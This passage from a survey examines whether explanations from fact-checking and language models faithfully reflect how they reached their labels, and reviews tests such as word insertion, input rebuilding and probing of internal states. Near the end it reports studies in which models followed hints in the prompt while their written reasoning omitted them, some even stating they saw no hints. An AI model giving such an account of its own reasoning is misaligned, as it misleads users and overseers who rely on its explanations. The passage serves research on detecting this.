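The interviewees were divided on faithfulness. Some would accept a clear explanation that they could show to readers even if it did not describe how the software had worked. An American journalist worried that the software might be "hallucinating the methodology". Warren and colleagues argue that both understandability and faithfulness matter, depending on the audience.

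### High scores for a misleading account

The methods described so far can't settle the American journalist's worry. One true claim in PUBHEALTH is that officials had warned the public of possible measles exposure in Pennsylvania. Suppose a classifier labels the claim true only because the accompanying article is written like a news agency report, a style that correlates with true claims in that dataset. A separate summariser then writes: "Pennsylvania's health department says that people in York County and Hershey may have been exposed to measles [1]."

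A reader who took the sentence as the classifier's reason would be wrong, because the measles warning played no part in the prediction. Yet the sentence entails the claim, contradicts nothing and cites the passage it came from. It would overlap well with a journalist's summary, and a reader would infer the right label from it and could check the source. It would also do well on the criteria in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, where twelve people ranked explanations in 2026 for helpfulness, coverage, lack of redundancy, consistency and overall quality.

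In a system with separate models, like Kotonya and Toni's, a developer could replace the classifier with a program that labels every claim "true". The summariser would still write the same sentence about measles and receive the same scores.

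## Testing whether the explanation is faithful to the classifier

If a developer can replace the classifier without changing the explanations, the explanations did not describe the classifier. This thought experiment relies on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many faithfulness tests, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A program that labels every claim "true" makes different predictions from a real classifier, so accurate explanations of the two should differ. But it is doubtful that models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. Two classifiers could agree on every claim even though one uses the evidence and the other recognises the style of a news agency.

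Other tests keep the same model and change its input. They rely on the assumption that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions about similar inputs, or that some parts of the input matter more than others. A single counterexample can disprove faithfulness, but proving it would require checking an enormous number of inputs.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against using the correct label in a faithfulness test, because wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones. They don't accept readers' success as evidence of faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Readers would do better with these highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

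### What each design guarantees

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, distinguish between an explanation that describes what led to the label and one that the label depended on. An explanation written after the label can describe the decision accurately, but the label can't have depended on it.

Using separate models to classify claims and generate explanations, as in Kotonya and Toni's PUBHEALTH work and AVeriTeC's baseline, guarantees neither, even when the generator is given the label.

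A joint model, which both predicts the label and generates the explanation, does not guarantee a faithful explanation either. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) point out in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* that a large network may learn to predict labels and imitate human explanations equally well without sharing information between the two tasks.

If a model generates the explanation first and the classifier receives nothing else, the label has to depend on the explanation. However, a model can hardly choose reasons without some idea of the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that it must first predict a label implicitly, and the explanation need not show how it made that prediction.

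Computing the label from the explanation by fixed rules, as ProoFVer and ProgramFC do, gives the strongest guarantee of faithfulness, but this guarantee doesn't cover how a neural network produced the individual steps.

### Why agreement proves little

An explanation and a label can agree because both follow from the evidence. Suppose two unrelated systems each give the correct label for 90% of claims in a two-label task, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of claims. Real systems tend to fail on the same difficult claims, so they would agree even more often. The 86.8% agreement between E-BART and its judge could therefore occur even if the explanations had no influence on the labels.

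Researchers usually treat agreement as necessary for faithfulness, but an explanation can be faithful without it. For the imagined classifier that rejected Johnson's oil-spill claim because of one word, the faithful explanation is "The claim contains the word *last*". A reader who doesn't know that the classifier rejects claims containing this word could not infer the label from the explanation, so it would score poorly on an agreement test.

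### Recovering the label from the explanation

Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the correct answer from human-written explanations, without the original input. They then tested it on generated explanations. The data came from e-SNLI and from CoS-E, which has explanations for multiple-choice questions about common sense. The table shows the classifier's accuracy.

| Source of the explanation | e-SNLI | CoS-E, three choices | CoS-E, five choices |
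|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.7% | 84.8% | 68.6% |
| Joint model | 90.5% | 62.0% | 53.2% |
| Model trained only to write explanations | 89.1% | 53.5% | 45.5% |

Learning to predict labels evidently helps a model write explanations that point to the correct answer. But the test compares the answer an explanation points to with the correct answer, not with the model's own prediction, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard it measures quality rather than faithfulness.

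The same experiments show that a strict explanation-first design lowers accuracy, because the classifier sees the explanation and the answer choices but not the question. For example, one question is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time", so the classifier has to guess the question. Adding the question to the human explanations raised accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% with three choices and from 68.6% to 80.8% with five.

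Some fact-checking justifications have the same problem. One justification in AVeriTeC, "The building used was indeed destroyed", leaves out most of the claim about North Korea. A classifier might still predict the right label from the word "indeed", and the justification would then pass the test without any reasoning about the evidence.

### Adding noise and comparing important words

Wiegreffe and colleagues also tested whether a joint model's label and explanation depend on the same internal processes. In the first test, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the numbers that represent the input. If the label changes while the explanation remains good, or the reverse, the two are unlikely to be closely connected.

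On the three-choice version of CoS-E, both outputs were stable up to a noise variance of 15 and unstable from 20. At 20, the answer to the hamburger question included "a hamburger is a hamburger", and at 25 the output was mostly quotation marks. The researchers took this as a sign of strong association between the two outputs. However, that much noise might degrade the outputs of two unrelated networks at about the same point, so a comparison with separately trained models would make the result more convincing.

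The second test compares the words that matter for each output:

1. Use gradients to rank the input words by their influence on the label.
2. Hide the top 10%, 20% or 30% of them and retrain the model.
3. Measure how much the explanations get worse, compared with hiding the same number of random words.
4. Repeat the procedure in reverse, ranking words by their influence on the explanation and measuring label accuracy.

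In both directions, hiding the important words did more damage than hiding random ones. But some words matter for any task involving a text. Without "1969" and "spill", for example, Johnson's claim would be of little use to either a classifier or a separate generator. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the two properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

### Inserting a word that changes the label

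Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, created a reason for the prediction themselves, so that they knew what the explanation should mention:

1. Run the model on an input and record its label.
2. Insert a word or short phrase that makes the model change the label.
3. Read the new explanation. If it mentions none of the inserted words, count it as unfaithful.

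In an invented example, the claim is "The council closed the library in 2019" and the evidence is that the library shut in March 2019 after the council withdrew its funding. A classifier gives "supported" a probability of 0.70, "refuted" 0.10 and "not enough info" 0.20. Inserting "abruptly" before "closed" changes the probabilities to 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70, so the label becomes "not enough info".

The new explanation is "The evidence does not say who decided to close the library." This is grounded and sounds reasonable, but the evidence had the same gap before the insertion, when the classifier accepted the claim. The explanation fails the test because it omits "abruptly." An explanation such as "The evidence does not say that the library closed abruptly" would pass.

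Atanasova and colleagues found suitable words by inserting random adjectives and adverbs, and by training an editing model to suggest insertions that would lead to a different label. The inserted word may not directly cause the change in label, since it could make the model attend to another part of the input. They thought this was rare but left it for later work.

### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

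Their other test checks whether the stated reasons are enough to produce the same label. It turns the reasons into a new input and runs the model on it. A different label counts as evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

For e-SNLI, this was possible because many explanations follow templates. In one example, a model labelled a pair of sentences "neutral" and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The pair rebuilt from this explanation had the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat". The model labelled the new pair "entailment" and explained that one sentence rephrases the other, which contradicts its first explanation.

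Atanasova and colleagues could rebuild inputs for at most 45% of the e-SNLI examples and found no way to do so for CoS-E. In the third dataset, ComVE, the model must choose which of two sentences violates common sense. They replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation and checked whether the model still chose the nonsensical one.

They compared two joint models with two systems that used separate models. The table gives the percentage of all test examples for which each test found an unfaithful explanation.

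| Design | Insertion, e-SNLI | Insertion, CoS-E | Insertion, ComVE | Rebuilding, e-SNLI | Rebuilding, ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, explanation written without the label | 34.6 | 51.1 | 48.2 | 7.7 | 36.9 |
| Joint, explanation written for the label | 31.1 | 48.6 | 42.9 | 7.8 | 40.3 |
| Separate, explanation first | 35.6 | 59.0 | 48.7 | 9.7 | 22.7 |
| Separate, one explanation for each possible label | 37.0 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 9.3 | 28.5 |

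Atanasova and colleagues found no consistent ranking of the designs. The joint model that wrote its explanation for a given label did best on every insertion test but worst on the rebuilding test on ComVE. The explanation-first system did best on that rebuilding test, but its classifier also received the original input, so its design gave a weaker guarantee of faithfulness than a strict pipeline.

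These percentages don't estimate how many explanations are unfaithful overall, because an explanation can fail the insertion test only if the researchers find a word that changes the label. A classifier whose labels rarely change will therefore look more faithful. When the label did change, the explanation omitted the inserted words 49–58% of the time on e-SNLI and 74–88% of the time on the other two datasets.

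This form of the rebuilding test can't be applied to most fact-checking explanations, because journalists' justifications don't follow simple templates. A researcher could give the classifier the explanation in place of the evidence, but the classifier might then predict the same label because of a verdict cue such as "the ad exaggerates".

### Measuring how much each word matters

Siegel and colleagues found that a model can always pass the insertion test by copying its whole input as the explanation, because the copy will mention every inserted word. They also objected to counting only changes of label. A shift in a label's probability from 49% to 51% can change the prediction and count as important, while a much larger shift from 1% to 49% may not count.

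Their replacement, the Correlational Counterfactual Test, measures how far each insertion moves the probabilities:

shift = ½ × Σ |probability after − probability before|

For "abruptly", this is ½ × (0.50 + 0 + 0.50) = 0.50. The test then calculates the correlation between the shift and whether the explanation mentions the word. Suppose four separate insertions into the library claim have these results:

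| Inserted word | Shift | Label changes | Explanation mentions the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| abruptly | 0.50 | Yes | No |
| permanently | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| old | 0.02 | No | No |
| small | 0.08 | No | No |

The label changed in two cases, and the original test finds the explanation unfaithful in one of them. The correlation between mentions and importance is 0.68, where 1 is the maximum and 0 means the two are unrelated. Copying the claim into the explanation no longer works, because the explanation would then mention "old" as readily as "permanently".

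Siegel and colleagues tried both tests on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. On ECQA, another set of commonsense questions, the largest model had an apparently low failure rate of 24.1% on the original test, but its correlation was only 0.083. Its explanations mentioned influential words because they repeated much of the input. On e-SNLI, the same model had a correlation of 0.411.

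All three models had higher correlations on ComVE when they wrote the explanation before the label, but lower ones on e-SNLI.

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 75 models and found weaknesses in their own score, which depends on how wordy the explanations are and how many insertions are influential. They therefore proposed F-AUROC, which uses prompts for shorter and longer explanations and compares the share of influential words that the explanations mention with the share of uninfluential ones.

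In the library example, the explanations mention half of the influential words and none of the others. If a prompt for longer explanations makes the model mention all four, F-AUROC is 0.75. The scale runs from 0.5 (no information) to 1 (perfect separation).

Larger and more capable models were more faithful on every measure in the 2025 study, but large models still failed on individual examples. At first, Qwen2.5-72B did not conclude that a man sweeping the ground was outdoors, on the grounds that he might have been inside a building. After the researchers inserted "greyish" before "building" elsewhere in the text, it gave the conclusion a probability of 93.8%. Its explanation, that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, did not mention "greyish".

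Rare label changes can also make a score misleading. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a version of the insertion test that counts every example whose label stays the same as a success. If ten of 1,000 changes to the input alter the label and the explanations mention none of the ten, the score is still 0.99. The paper therefore also reports the share of label-altering changes that the explanations mention, which is zero in this example.

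### Removing evidence from FEVER claims

Wiegreffe and colleagues' tests, the 2023 tests and the Llama 2 experiments used only NLI and commonsense tasks. One of the clearest results for fact-checking concerns selected sentences instead of free text. In *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021) trained a BERT-based joint model on FEVER claims labelled supported or refuted. They rewarded the model for selecting sentences that were enough for it to predict the same label, and penalised it if it still predicted that label without them.

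With ordinary training, the model kept its label for 85.1% of claims when it received only the selected sentences. The extra training raised this to 97.4%. But when the researchers removed the selected sentences and left the rest, the model still kept its label for 83.6% of claims, slightly fewer than the 85.1% before the extra training.

Some pages contain several sentences that settle the claim, which would explain part of this result. The model had also learned to use the claim's wording, since it reached an F1 of 75.6 with the claim alone, compared with 89.3 with the evidence. The extra training reduced the claim-only score slightly, to 73.4.

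A better explanation can hide this bias. In one example, the claim is that the actress Zoey Deutch "did not portray" Rosemarie Hathaway in *Vampire Academy*. The original model selected a sentence giving only her name, birth date and profession, which can't refute the claim. After the extra training, it selected a sentence stating that she is known for playing the role. Both versions gave "refuted" a probability of 0.99. The new sentence is a much better reason, but the model's confidence may still have come from "did not", which Schuster and colleagues found mostly in FEVER's refuted claims.

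Faithfulness training also slightly reduced agreement with the sentences that annotators had marked, from an F1 of 93.9 to 93.3. This is not necessarily a fault, because a faithful explanation should differ from the annotations when the classifier relies on something that people would consider irrelevant.

### Summarising what influenced a rumour classifier

In *Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification*, Bilal, Nakov and colleagues (2024) tried to base free-text explanations on the classifier's own decision. Their data came from PHEME, a collection of social media conversations about rumours during events such as the 2014 Ottawa shooting. A neural network reads each conversation and labels the rumour true, false or unverified.

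To explain the label, the system scores each post by its influence on the prediction, keeps the more influential posts and has BART summarise them. For a rumour from Ottawa labelled "unverified", one summary said that most users were sceptical and some asked where the confirmation came from.

ChatGPT then judged which label each explanation supported. The best summaries used the top half of the posts that favoured the prediction. They supported the classifier's label in 30.41% of 1,233 conversations, supported a different label in 46.47%, and were uninformative in 22.11%. These shares add up to 99%, so one may be a misprint.

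Bilal and colleagues call the first group faithful, although this is again a test of agreement. Their explanations matched the classifier's label more often than general-purpose summaries of the whole conversation, which matched in 22.55% of cases, but mostly because fewer of their explanations were uninformative. Among explanations that supported any label, about 40% of theirs matched the classifier's, compared with 37% of the general summaries, which were produced without using the classifier.

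ChatGPT was also an imperfect judge. When two annotators inferred labels from informative explanations, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with ChatGPT only 68% of the time. ChatGPT's most common mistake was to choose "unverified" where an annotator chose "true".

The selection of posts carries information about the classifier that the general summary lacks, but BART can lose this information by changing the posts' meaning or emphasis. The network also uses the pattern of replies, and a summary of the words is poorly suited to explaining a prediction based on who replied to whom.

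### Explaining why the classifier is unsure

Some of the fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed did not know what to do with a confidence score. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, a system that explains the uncertainty behind such a score. CLUE uses the model's attention, the internal weights that link words to one another, to find the most important links between phrases in the claim and in the evidence. GPT-4o then labels whether the linked phrases agree or conflict, and the original model writes its verdict and an explanation based on these links.

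Sun and colleagues adapted the insertion test to two fact-checking datasets, HealthVer and DRUID. In place of the shift in label probabilities, they measured the change in entropy:

entropy = −Σ probability × log(probability)

Entropy is highest when all labels are equally likely and zero when one label is certain. A faithful explanation of uncertainty should mention inserted words more often when they change the entropy.

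Without CLUE's links, explanations from three language models had correlations between −0.03 and −0.13 across the two datasets, so they mentioned influential words slightly less often than uninfluential ones. The better version of CLUE, which also makes the model attend mainly to the linked phrases, raised the correlation to at most 0.102, which accounts for only about 1% of the variation.

This score does not measure faithfulness to the verdict. In the library example, "abruptly" swaps the probabilities of "supported" and "not enough info". This changes the label but leaves the entropy the same, so Sun and colleagues' test would show no effect from the word.

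### Looking inside the model

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that many of these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, a weaker property than faithfulness. For example, the insertion test compares an input with a label and an explanation but doesn't examine the computation that connects them.

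*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's internal representations instead. One example is a question about the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. The answer is Sweden, and the connecting fact is that Ingmar Bergman directed it. The method uses another tool to translate the model's internal states into words, then checks whether they include the name the model gives in its explanation. If they do, the explanation counts as faithful.

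When Gemma 2 models correctly answered a set of two-step questions, 48.4% of the smallest model's explanations passed the test, compared with 68.8% of the largest model's. These questions were not fact-checks, but checking a claim about the birthplace of a film's director also requires connecting two facts.

Finding "Bergman" inside the model still doesn't prove that the model used the name to reach its answer. A second version of Bhan and colleagues' method comes closer to testing that by estimating a concept's influence on the prediction. Both versions require access to the model's internal states, so outside researchers can't use them on models that companies offer only as a service.

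In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) ranked models' explanations with two faithfulness measures and found that the rankings could differ substantially on which explanations were the most faithful. A score from a single measure may therefore reflect the measure as much as the system.

### When a model reasons before its verdict

Many recent fact-checkers use a language model that writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought, and then a verdict. The verdict can depend on something the reasoning leaves out, because the model also has the whole prompt in its input.

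In a 2023 study, Turpin and colleagues added text to prompts to suggest a particular answer, according to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026). The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their written reasoning never mentioned it. Later work found the same in models trained specifically to reason, some of which used a hint in the prompt and wrote that they saw no hints.

The same problem could arise in fact-checking, although these experiments did not test it. Suppose a user writes "I'm fairly sure this is false" before pasting in a claim. The model might choose "refuted" because of that remark, then write three paragraphs about the evidence. Every sentence could be grounded in that evidence, and the reader would still have no way of knowing that a different remark would have changed the verdict.

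*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) claims in its full title that such reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The claim has some merit, since an incomplete account may accurately describe the steps it includes. But that does little to reassure a fact-checker if the account omits the step that decided the verdict.

Bhan and colleagues describe a method that tests a model's reasoning by making the model unlearn the knowledge expressed in its reasoning steps. If the answer then changes, the model probably needed that knowledge. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a framework for testing how reliable such measures are.

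A developer can check for a suspected influence more simply, without relying on the written reasoning, by deleting the user's remark or changing the speaker's name and running the same claim and evidence again.
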